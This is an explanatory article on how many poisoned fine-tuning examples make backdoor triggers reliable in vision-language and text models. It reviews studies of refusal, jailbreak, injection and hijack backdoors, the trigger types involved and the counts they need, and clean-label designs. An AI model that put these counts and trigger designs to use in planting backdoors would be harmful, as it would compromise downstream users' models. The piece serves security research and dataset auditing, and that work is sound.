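# How much poisoned data makes a backdoor trigger reliable in a fine-tuned multimodal model

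## What is a backdoor in a multimodal model, and how does fine-tuning data create one?

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a machine-learning model misbehave only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a patch of pixels, an object in a scene or a sound. The model works normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early example, a street-sign detector that identifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when a yellow Post-it note is stuck to it.

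Multimodal models handle more than one kind of data. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, and other models accept sound. Developers usually fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the task they care about. Anyone who can add to that set can plant a backdoor by including poisoned examples that pair the trigger with the output the attacker wants. The number of poisoned examples needed depends partly on how these models work internally.

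### The parts of the model, and which of them fine-tuning changes

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical vectors, roughly one for each small region. A projection layer converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the written instruction and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the widely copied LLaVA model this way in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, with a single matrix as the projection layer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts, with a small two-layer network as the projection layer. Models that take in sound typically use an audio encoder in place of the vision encoder.

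In the basic design, everything the language model receives about the image passes through the projection layer. A visual trigger can therefore affect the answer only if it changes the projected vectors.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to change all three parts. Liu and colleagues first trained only the projection layer, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained the projection layer and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and responses. The vision encoder stayed frozen, with its parameters unchanged, throughout. The primer *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a lighter version of this training that updates only a subset of the language model's parameters, while *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that the developers of Qwen2.5-VL unfroze all three components in their second training stage. In OpenFlamingo, an older open model, the encoder and the language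 model both stay frozen, and only the modules connecting them are trained.

A backdoor can form even when fine-tuning changes only a small part of the model. *ProjLens* (2026) fine-tuned only the projection layer of LLaVA-1.5, with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. Four different backdoors formed, with attack success rates (the share of triggered test inputs on which the model did what the attacker wanted) between 82% and 98.3%.

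### How the loss produces a conditional rule

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers to given inputs. Each example consists of an image *I*, an instruction *x* and an answer *y*. The model assigns the answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the image, the instruction and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average of the negative logarithm of that probability over all *N* examples:

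L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ | Iᵢ, xᵢ)

An answer with probability 0.5 contributes about 0.7 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 contributes about 4.6, so the loss is high when the model assigns the given answer a low probability. Only answer tokens count toward the loss. Liu and colleagues gave the model the image and instruction as context but did not train it to reproduce them.

Now suppose an attacker adds *M* poisoned examples. The training software applies the same formula to the whole pool, and nothing in the formula distinguishes the two groups. Sorting the terms by origin gives

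L = (1 − r) · L(clean) + r · L(poisoned), where r = M / (N + M)

Here L(clean) and L(poisoned) are the average losses within each group, and *r* is the poisoning rate. Papers often write this formula more loosely. ProjLens and the benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025) both add the two averages without weights, which, taken literally, would count the two groups equally however few poisoned examples there were. In ordinary fine-tuning, the poisoned group's weight is its share of the data.

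A hypothetical example shows which behaviour this loss favours. Suppose the fine-tuning data contains 20,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones whose answer is a refusal. A good answer on a clean example has a loss of 1, a badly wrong answer has a loss of 20, and a learned refusal on a poisoned example has a loss of 0.1.

| What the model does | Cost per clean example | Cost per poisoned example | Average loss |
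|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the trigger | 1 | 20 | 1.19 |
| Refuses everything | 20 | 0.1 | 19.80 |
| Refuses only when the trigger is present | 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The conditional rule has the lowest loss because the two groups have different inputs, so one rule can fit both. Refusing everything has a much higher loss because the clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones a hundred to one. The clean data therefore trains the model to keep the backdoor off for clean inputs, even if nobody included it for that purpose. But the conditional rule's loss is only 0.2 lower than that of ignoring the trigger, so training may end before the model has learned it.

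The model learns that rule through small training steps, each of which adjusts the parameters to make a handful of answers more likely. At the start, the model already gives clean answers a fair probability and the attacker's answer almost none, so each poisoned example causes a large correction. Apart from the trigger, a poisoned image looks like any other image, so part of that correction also makes refusal more likely on clean inputs. This raises the loss on clean examples, and their corrections then make refusal less likely. After these opposing corrections, the model can still link refusal to the trigger, the one thing that the poisoned examples share and the clean ones lack.

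*ProjLens* measured this spillover in a model fine-tuned with a refusal backdoor. The normalised probability of refusal on clean images rose from 13.3% to 50.9%, although the model still answered them normally, and it reached 97.1% on triggered images. The researchers found that fine-tuning had shifted the projected vectors of all images, clean and triggered, in nearly the same direction, one associated with the opening words of a refusal. They attribute the difference in behaviour to the size of the shift, which the trigger alters. Because the model picks the most likely next token, a clean image can move toward refusal without changing the answer. Fine-tuning therefore changes the probabilities on clean images much more than the answers, and the thin margin plausibly leaves room for misfires.

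All this requires the model to tell triggered inputs from clean ones. ProjLens also tested a small patch and a small area of noise, which had attack success rates of 1.5% and 7.65%. A classifier trained to separate triggered from clean images using only the projected vectors scored 19 and 56 for these two failures, and 71 to 98 for the four backdoors that worked, where 100 is perfect. *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang et al., 2024) describes the same obstacle in models with a frozen encoder. If the encoder gives a clean image and its triggered copy nearly identical features, the two parts of the loss train the model to give different answers to what is effectively the same input, so it learns the backdoor poorly.

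### Who the attacker is

A data-only attacker can add training examples but cannot change how the model is trained. *CBV* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the attacker knows nothing about the victim's model or training procedure, publishes a poisoned dataset on a public repository, and waits for someone to download it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) suggests this threat is realistic. It identified images in a public collection of 400 million whose web domains anyone could buy for $1,000 in total. In a test on a local copy, used to avoid harming anyone, replacing 1,000 images changed the trained model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. That experiment concerned pretraining and used no trigger, so it is evidence of how easily an attacker can reach the data, but not of how many examples a backdoor needs.

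A training-control attacker runs the fine-tuning and releases the finished model. In the scenario Gu and colleagues consider, a user hands the training to an outside firm and accepts the returned model if it scores well enough on held-out data. The firm may alter the training settings or even set the parameters by hand. Later attacks on multimodal models use this control in more elaborate ways. In *Phantasia* (2026), the attacker fine-tunes on equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples and uses a specially trained "teacher" model to guide the training of the released model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) presents two attacks, TrojVLM and VLOOD, that rely on custom loss functions.

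Poison counts from the second kind of attack do not apply to the first. An attacker who controls training can increase the weight of poisoned examples in the loss. With a weight of 50 each, 200 poisoned examples count as much as 10,000 unweighted ones. The attacker can also choose which parts of the model to train, add a training stage for the trigger, test the result and start again if it misfires. A data-only attacker gets one attempt, within a training procedure someone else controls, and may never see the result. Inference in the other direction is safer, because an attacker who controls training can also run plain fine-tuning on the same poisoned data.

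Published work does not always separate attackers who only supply data from those who also control training. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studies poisoned instruction data, which suggests a data-only attack, but its loss has an adjustable weight between the clean and poisoned parts. The attacker's knowledge also matters. In VL-Trojan, the attacker supplies only data but is assumed to know the victim's vision encoder. An image trigger alone succeeded 99.9% of the time when designed with that encoder, but only 0.7%, 1.1% and 64.6% of the time when designed with three others. The number of poisoned examples that a well-informed attacker needs may therefore be a poor guide to how many an uninformed attacker needs.

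### What counts as a reliable trigger

A backdoor's reliability is assessed with three measurements. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor behaviour appears. The false triggering rate is the share of trigger-free test inputs on which that behaviour appears anyway. Performance on clean inputs is the model's score on its ordinary task, compared with the score of a comparable model without the backdoor. The following figures are invented.

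| Model | Attack success rate | False triggering rate | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 0% | 76% |
| A: refuses when triggered | 98% | 1% | 75% |
| B: refuses when triggered | 98% | 90% | 8% |
| C: adds an advertisement when triggered | 98% | 60% | 75% |
| D: refuses when triggered | 40% | 0% | 76% |

A, B and C are equally successful when the trigger is present, but they differ in how often they show the target behavior without it. B refuses nearly everything, and the trigger raises its refusal rate by only eight percentage points. C adds an advertisement to most responses even without the trigger, but this is harder to catch because the answer before it is correct, so a test that grades only the answer misses it. D usually fails to respond to the trigger, though it never misfires. Even A is less precise than its 1% false triggering rate suggests, because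 most inputs in real use carry no trigger, and a million of those would produce 10,000 misfires.

Model B is realistic. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports false triggering rates of up to 80% after ordinary fine-tuning of models that control simulated household agents. In a milder case from *BackdoorVLM*, one poisoned model complied with harmful requests 32.3% of the time with the trigger and 26.1% of the time without it. The original model had complied 35.6% of the time before any poisoning, so the 32.3% rate is not good evidence that the attack even partly succeeded.

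Studies also define success differently. For its refusal backdoor, BackdoorVLM requires the exact refusal sentence. Liang and colleagues, in *VL-Trojan*, count any wrong output that contains the target word, "banana", as a success. The second test is easier to pass, so the same success rate in both studies may not mean that the triggers are equally reliable.

The better baseline for measuring a backdoor's effect on clean performance is a model fine-tuned on the clean examples alone, rather than the model before fine-tuning. VL-Trojan includes this comparison, and the captioning score was 87.17 without poisoning and 87.19 with it. In the ProjLens refusal experiment, accuracy on clean questions rose from 57.9% before fine-tuning to 66.7% after, but the training data included many clean examples of the same task, so the rise doesn't show that the backdoor did no damage. The result also depends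 on the test. In another ProjLens experiment, with a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, the model improved on clean inputs from the fine-tuning task, but its score on a separate test of whether it reports objects that are not there fell from 80.2% to 62.5%.

### From BadNets to poisoned instructions

Gu and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits, adding copies of training images with a few bright pixels in one corner and a false label. The classifier mislabelled more than 99% of triggered test digits as intended, and poisoned images making up 10% of the training data were enough. In one set of these experiments, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a test with street signs, a classifier labelled more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

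Later the same year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) defined a weaker attacker, who adds a few poisoned examples to the training data but doesn't control training or have access to the learning system. Today's studies use this data-only attacker.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) extended backdoor attacks to multimodal models that learn to match images with captions. One of its datasets held 3 million captioned images from the internet, and none of the poisoned models had a statistically significant drop in accuracy. According to *CleanCLIP* (2023), a later paper on defences, the backdoor required poisoning just 0.01% of the training data.

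Those models only matched or classified inputs. Vision-language models write free text, and developers fine-tune them on sets of images, instructions and responses, often obtained from outsiders. In 2024, VL-Trojan applied the attack to this kind of data, using 116 poisoned examples. An attacker could now make a model output a whole sentence, and later work made models refuse requests, insert advertising or comply with harmful requests.

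### Turning rates into counts

The figures in this history, 10%, 0.01% and 116 examples, are hard to compare because two are rates and one is a count. The poison count is the poisoning rate times the size of the training set. A low rate can still mean hundreds of poisoned examples in a large dataset. A rate of 0.2% in a set of 350,000 examples means 700 poisoned ones, and 0.01% of 3 million captioned images is 300. The same count can also yield different rates. VL-Trojan's 116 examples were 0.5% of one dataset and 0.16% of another, because the second was about three times as large.

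A poisoning rate can be calculated as a share of the clean examples or of all examples, so it matters which one a study uses. BackdoorVLM adds 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean ones and reports a rate of roughly 1%. The poisoned share of all 20,200 examples is 0.99%, so the choice makes no practical difference there. The gap is larger at higher rates. ProjLens divides by the clean data, so its 10% rate is 9.1% of the total. Phantasia uses equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, which gives a rate of 100% of the clean data or 50% of the total.

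*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) uses a third base for its percentages. Its "poison-rate" is the share of images replaced within a single class, so in a dataset with ten classes of equal size, a poison-rate of 10% is only 1% of the training data. The attacker replaces clean images instead of adding poisoned ones, so the total number of images stays fixed.

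It is worth keeping both the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned examples, because they support different predictions. If whether a backdoor forms depends on the rate, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples for a dataset ten times larger, but if it depends on the number, the same few hundred are enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the number matters in text-only models.

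## How many poisoned examples are needed, and does their number or their share matter?

In text-only models, the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in models of very different sizes with 250 poisoned documents each. In fine-tuning, a few dozen to about a hundred poisoned examples had much the same effect among 1,000 examples as among 100,000. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly in a vision-language model. Existing results mostly suggest that the number matters more there too, but the number needed depends heavily on the trigger, the training procedure and whether the poisoned answers look wrong.

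### Pretraining on text

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge general collection. Earlier work on poisoning this stage assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the collection, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in these experiments. If attackers needed that much, large models would be hard to poison.

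Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, with the largest getting more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text, which trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

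The team measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and it rises steeply when text turns into gibberish. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

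In this comparison, though, the larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden an effect of diluting the poisoned documents. The team therefore trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. The attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, although a fourfold range is narrow.

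In a further experiment, the researchers tested a backdoor that switches the output from English to German in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from a halfway point, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Runs trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, regardless of the poisoning rate. The amount of clean text the model had been trained on beforehand made no difference either. The researchers started poisoning after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (a batch is the group of examples a model processes before each update), and each time four fully poisoned batches produced a strong backdoor.

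### Fine-tuning on text

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the situation of most multimodal models. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They kept the model fixed and increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, which barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. One model, fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger. It refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar but incorrect phrase.

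However, this design did not test whether the backdoor still works when refusals outnumber poisoned examples. For every poisoned example, the dataset contained one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless instructions, and only this part grew as the dataset grew. Unlike the refusals, harmless instructions do little to counteract a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers.

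An experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo largely fills this gap. It used the German-switching backdoor. The clean examples were all questions with English answers, so each one trained the model to answer in English instead. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. The researchers tested most numbers of poisoned examples only once in the largest dataset, so the results can't rule out a modest effect of dataset size.

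The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more than Llama to learn the harmful-request backdoor. The reason is unclear because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

### What the fitted formulas add

Souly and colleagues also ran an automated search for simple formulas that fit their results. For Llama, the search produced

s = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

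where *s* is the attack success rate, *n* is the total number of examples and β is the poison count. As β grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero and *s* rises toward 0.86. Solving for a success rate of 50% shows how little the size of the dataset matters.

| Total examples | Poison count for 50% success | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 0.19% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.02% |

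The number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. At 10 million examples the formula gives 22 or 23, though nobody has tested it at that size.

The formulas are less useful for predicting how many examples a reliable trigger takes. The Llama formula never gives a success rate above 86%, yet the researchers measured 96% in the model described above. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they report s = (2/n)^(0.9^β), which predicts 80% success with 32 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and 37 in the largest, but the experiments needed 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the difference, since replacing 0.9 with 0.94 gives 54 and 63. The researchers also warn that small changes to the data or to the search could produce a different formula. The weak effect of dataset size is therefore better supported than any particular count.

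### Why the count can matter more than the share

At first sight these findings conflict with the loss formula for fine-tuning, in which the weight of the poisoned examples is their share of the data, r = M / (N + M). But a larger dataset also means more training updates. If each batch holds *B* examples, one pass through the data takes (N + M) / B updates. Multiplying the number of updates by the average poisoned share of each gives

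(N + M) / B × M / (N + M) = M / B

The number of clean examples, *N*, cancels out. Extra clean data lowers the poisoned share of the average update but raises the number of updates in the same proportion. The poisoned examples' total effect therefore depends only on their number, unless the clean examples undo it. They may undo little of it, because the trigger never appears in them and so they carry no direct information about how to respond to it.

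This reasoning assumes that the developer trains on the whole dataset. If training stops after a fixed number of updates, the model sees fewer of the poisoned examples when the dataset is larger, and their share matters again. If training makes several passes over the data, the model sees each poisoned example several times. The models in the Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments saw each example once, whereas studies of vision-language models often repeat their data, so 100 poisoned examples can mean quite different amounts of exposure in different studies.

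How poisoned examples are distributed across batches also seems to matter. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of a batch from 10% to 50%. When the share was higher, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to reach the same success rate. They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Ten poisoned examples in one batch produce a single averaged update, while the same ten spread over ten batches produce ten updates, with the model changing slightly between them.

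In a hypothetical fine-tuning run with batches of 32, a dataset of 1,000 examples takes about 31 updates, and 100 randomly placed poisoned examples would reach nearly all of them. In a dataset of 100,000, the same 100 examples would land in about 98 different batches. If the hypothesis is right, spreading the poison across more batches partly offsets its dilution in a larger dataset. Experiments with very high poisoning rates would then overstate how many poisoned examples a sparser attack needs. The researchers leave the hypothesis for future work but expect the effect to be small in realistic attacks, where batches rarely contain much poison.

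### Learning rate and order

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. In the German-switching experiment with 1,000 examples, cutting GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker who controls only the data usually doesn't know the learning rate, so they can't closely predict how many poisoned examples they need. Anyone trying to set a safe limit on the number of unchecked examples in a dataset faces the same uncertainty.

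The order of the training data also matters. Souly and colleagues' attack worked best when they mixed the poisoned examples evenly through Llama's fine-tuning data. With a constant learning rate, placing 100 poisoned examples at the end also worked well, but placing 20 there did not. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, placing poisoned examples at the end failed because the last updates were too small.

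The amount of clean data did matter in one of these tests. When the poison came last, the model needed fewer poisoned examples after a short run of harmless instructions than after one ten times longer. The researchers have no good explanation but suggest that the earlier training somehow makes the backdoor harder to learn. They are inconsistent about poison placed at the beginning, describing 20 examples as sufficient in the text but calling early poison mostly ineffective in a figure caption. Later clean training can erase a backdoor, so the effect of early poison may depend on how much clean training follows it.

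Training software normally shuffles the data, so an attacker who controls only the data cannot set the training order. Shuffling also produces the even mixture of poisoned and clean examples that worked best. If a developer trains on several datasets one after another, the count from a shuffled experiment may not apply.

### Does the rule hold for vision-language models?

Testing the rule requires holding the number of poisoned examples fixed while varying the amount of clean data. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a vision-language model. The closest substitute is *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which varied dataset size and poisoning rate in separate experiments.

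Their trigger is a mismatch between the picture and the question. For example, a user might ask about a red curtain when the one in the picture is white, or about a dog when the picture shows a cat. The researchers made these mismatches by changing either the question or the picture, and trained the model to respond to them with a preset word. Their poisoning rates are shares of the clean data, so 5% of 1,000 clean examples and 1% of 5,000 both come to 50 poisoned examples. The table compares these two cases for Qwen2-VL-7B on the VQAv2 question set.

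| Mismatch | Success with 1,000 clean | Success with 5,000 clean | False triggering with 1,000 clean | False triggering with 5,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, changed in the question | 89.5% | 89.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Colour, changed in the picture | 81.9% | 77.0% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Object, changed in the picture | 98.7% | 83.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Object, changed in the question | 47.2% | 94.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

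If only the share mattered, five times as much clean data should have lowered success in every row. Success fell clearly in one row and slightly in another, stayed the same in a third and was much higher in the last. For the mismatch in the last row, success was even lower, at 35.9%, with 150 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones, but 99.9% with 250 and 5,000. Swings that large suggest that results can vary greatly between training runs, which weakens this evidence. The comparison is evidence against the idea that only the share matters, but it can't establish that the count alone decides the outcome.

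The pattern is more consistent for false triggering, which was lower with more clean data in all four rows, though in one row it was close to zero to begin with. Clean examples train the model to keep the backdoor off, so a small dataset could produce a trigger that usually works but also misfires, while a larger one with the same number of poisoned examples produces a more precise trigger.

The success rates in this study also overstate how often a single mismatch would work. Zhong and colleagues tried several mismatches on each test item, such as several wrong colours, and counted the item as a success if any one of them produced the preset word.

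### Published counts compared

The table below collects results for backdoors that change a single answer. Attacks on robots usually have to change a whole sequence of movements, and researchers count the poisoned data for these attacks in demonstrations. The ranges for Zhong and colleagues cover the VQAv2 and GQA question sets. Liang and colleagues combined 350,000 examples from several sources to imitate the large, noisy datasets that developers use. *Phantasia* trains models to answer a hidden question chosen by the attacker instead of the user's question.

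| Study | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Model | Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 50 | 1% of clean data | Qwen2-VL-7B | Wrong colour in the question | 82–90% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 50 | 1% of clean data | Qwen2-VL-7B | Recoloured object in the picture | 44–77% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 50 | 1% of clean data | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Recoloured object in the picture | 79–88% |
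| Zhong and colleagues | 250 | 5% of clean data | Qwen2-VL-7B | Recoloured object in the picture | 94–98% |
| Liang and colleagues | 700 | 0.2% | OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 or Otter | Four kinds | Up to 97% |
| *Phantasia* | 1,000 | 50% of all data | BLIP | Faint noise over the picture | 20% on captions, 73% on questions (similarity scores) |

The poisoning rate predicts success poorly across these studies. A rate of 0.2% was enough in the collection of 350,000, whereas several image triggers in *BackdoorVLM* did poorly at about 1% and became reliable only at about 5%. The number of poisoned examples fits the results better, since the 0.2% rate meant 700 examples and the 1% rate meant only 200. These studies used different models, triggers and tests of success, so the pattern is only suggestive. "Up to 97%" also describes the best result, so the other triggers may have done worse.

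Within a single study, triggers became more reliable as poisoned examples were added. When Zhong and colleagues recoloured objects in pictures from GQA, Qwen2-VL-7B responded to 43.7% of triggered items after 50 poisoned examples, 83.3% after 100 and 94.3% after 250. The larger Llama model started higher, at 79.0%, and reached 95.0%. Because the clean data stayed at 5,000 examples, the poisoned share rose with the count, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that 50 examples can be too few for a trigger that becomes reliable at 250.

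The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the trigger. The same researchers trained Qwen2-VL-7B with 250 poisoned examples in which the trigger was a small white square in the corner of the picture. This trigger worked 1.6% of the time on colour questions from VQAv2. A special word at the start of the question, also trained with 250 examples, worked every time.

### When more poisoned data stops helping

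*Phantasia* seems to show that extra poisoned data can fail to make a trigger more reliable. Tripling the poisoned examples from 1,000 to 3,000 raised the attack success rate only from 20.42% to 20.51% on image captioning and from 73.07% to 73.27% on question answering, even though both rates were well short of 100%.

The captioning figure, however, measures how closely the model's output resembled a reference slogan written by another model, not how often the trigger worked. The trigger made the model write an advertising slogan inspired by the picture when the user had asked for a description. Two good slogans for the same picture can have little in common, so a model could respond to the trigger every time and still score poorly. A separate automated judge checked only whether the output followed the attacker's task, and found that it did in 100% of triggered captions and none of the clean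 ones.

The study's captioning results also support this reading. The similarity score was 20.4% for BLIP, 11.3% for BLIP-2 and 14.0% for LLaVA, while the judge's score was 100% for all three. The captioning trigger had therefore reached the judge's maximum score by 1,000 examples, and more data could only have improved the wording of the slogans. No experiment used fewer than 1,000 poisoned examples, so a reliable trigger could need far fewer.

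The question-answering result is harder to interpret because the study reports no separate judge's score for BLIP on this task. The hidden question was which colours were most prominent in the picture, so the missing 27% could include both trigger failures and answers that named the colours differently from the reference.

*Phantasia* assumes an attacker who controls training, but it also tests ordinary fine-tuning of BLIP on clean and poisoned examples. This scored 72.7% on the same questions, against 73.1% for the full method, so the special training hardly helped on this task. A more serious limitation is that half of the data was poisoned, a share that few attackers who control only the data could achieve.

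### Poisoned examples with correct answers

In nearly all the experiments so far, the answers in the poisoned examples are visibly wrong because they contain gibberish, German or an irrelevant word. An attacker can avoid this by altering only the picture and keeping a true caption. Researchers call this a "clean-label" attack because the label, here the caption or answer, is correct.

Correct answers make the backdoor harder to learn. Training pushes up a token's score in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model already assigns to it. That factor is 0.99 for a wrong answer with a probability of 0.01, but only 0.1 for a correct answer with a probability of 0.9. The ordinary contents of the picture are also enough to predict a correct answer, whereas the trigger is the only feature that reliably goes with a wrong one. Without some additional technique, a correct-looking example should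 therefore teach the backdoor much more weakly, and an attacker would need many more of them.

*CBV* partially tests this for images. The backdoor was meant to make a model describe people as dogs, and a test counted as a success if the output contained the word "dog". All the attacks used a poisoning rate of 5%. Across four vision-language models and two tasks, five older clean-label methods designed for classifiers succeeded between 5% and 15% of the time. Of the five attacks that used wrong answers, four succeeded between about 88% and 95% of the time, and the fifth between 56% and 66%. At the same poisoning rate, correct-looking examples were therefore usually far less effective than examples with wrong answers.

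The study's own clean-label attack was the exception, with success rates of 84% to 88%. It uses an image generator to alter ordinary pictures so that their internal features resemble those of triggered pictures. The altered pictures still look natural and match their captions. In effect, the attacker puts more information about the trigger into each example. When the researchers removed the text that guides the generator, which is one source of that information, success on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 85.8% to 74.5%.

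Even so, the attack needed a fair amount of poisoned data. On LLaVA-1.5 it succeeded about 60% of the time at a poisoning rate of 2% and nearly 80% at 4%. The researchers stopped at 5% because higher rates damaged the model's ordinary performance. These figures can't show how many correct-looking examples have the same effect as one wrong one, because *CBV* compared the attacks at a fixed rate and didn't increase the poison in the weaker ones until they matched the stronger ones.

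The results do show that careful design can replace much of the extra data. The low counts from Souly and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues, which someone might use to assess a dataset, come from examples with plainly wrong answers that a reviewer has some chance of noticing. An attacker who wants every example to pass inspection needs either more examples or the skill to design ones that each teach the model more.

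## Which kinds of trigger are learned from few examples?

Vision-language models learn text triggers from fewer examples than image triggers. With about 200 poisoned examples, a rare word can activate most backdoors almost every time, while a small image patch almost never works. With 1,000 examples, the patch also becomes reliable for at least some backdoor behaviours. Sound triggers vary just as widely. A change in speaking speed can work every time after at most a hundred examples, while a change in loudness hardly works.

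### Words, patches and whole-image patterns

*BackdoorVLM* offers the broadest comparison, because it changes the trigger while keeping the models and clean data the same. The researchers fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, on 20,000 clean captions, questions and dialogues. They added 200 poisoned examples (about 1% of the clean data), and in a follow-up on LLaVA-1.5 they added 1,000 (about 5%). Except when testing the training method itself, they trained the language model and the projection layer and froze the vision encoder.

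They tested twelve attacks, of which three used text triggers, five used image triggers and four combined the two. The attacks aimed at five behaviours:

- Refusal: the model gives a fixed refusal sentence.
- Injection: the model answers normally, then adds a fixed phrase.
- Jailbreak: the model complies with a harmful request.
- Substitution: the model calls a car a banana but otherwise describes the scene correctly.
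- Hijack: the model answers as if the picture were the Mona Lisa.

The table gives attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5 for four of the triggers. The patch is a small square of noise that appears in a different place in each picture. The stripes are a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, and the blended trigger is a faint cartoon laid over it.

| Poison count | Trigger | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Substitution | Hijack |
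|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Rare word | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 73.0% | 98.4% |
| 200 | Blended cartoon | 97.3% | 93.5% | 95.4% | 70.2% | 93.8% |
| 200 | Stripes | 0% | 0% | 31.0% | 25.1% | 8.6% |
| 200 | Patch | 0% | 0% | 32.3% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | Blended cartoon | 99.4% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 77.8% | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | Stripes | 98.8% | 99.8% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 92.3% |
| 1,000 | Patch | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 71.7% | 65.4% |

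The word was just as effective on Qwen2.5-VL, with success rates of at least 99% on all four behaviours other than substitution. Using several rare words or an ordinary-looking sentence as the trigger instead made little difference on those four.

With 200 examples, the patch had even less effect than the table suggests. LLaVA-1.5 sometimes showed the jailbreak and substitution behaviours without any trigger, so the patch raised the rate of each by only about six percentage points. Zhong and colleagues' special word and white square differed just as sharply.

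The patch's success rate on refusal rose from 0% with 200 examples to 99% with 1,000. The researchers tested nothing in between, so the number needed for a reliable patch could be anywhere in that range. Even with 1,000 examples, the patch failed on about a third of the hijack tests, and the stripes failed on about a third of the jailbreak tests. The researchers' description of every image trigger as consistently successful at that level therefore overstates the results.

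The researchers attribute the blended cartoon's early success to its size. They mapped which parts of two example images most influenced the model. For the patch, the influence was concentrated on the patch itself. For the cartoon, it was spread out, which suggests that part of the cartoon may be enough to activate the backdoor.

Size can't be the only explanation, though, because the stripes also cover the whole picture and had no effect on refusal with 200 examples. The researchers suggest that the models are robust to this sort of wave pattern. A cartoon contains the kinds of shapes that vision encoders learn from captioned pictures, so it may change the encoder's output more than faint stripes do. *ProjLens* supports the general idea, since the triggers that failed there were the ones a classifier had most trouble detecting in the projected vectors.

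How well image triggers work also depends more on the model. With 200 examples, the blended cartoon succeeded between 29.9% and 72.2% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, well below its results on LLaVA-1.5. The follow-up with 1,000 examples did not test Qwen2.5-VL, so it doesn't show how many examples that model would need. All these tests used photographs similar to the training pictures, and a blended pattern may do worse on pictures in another style.

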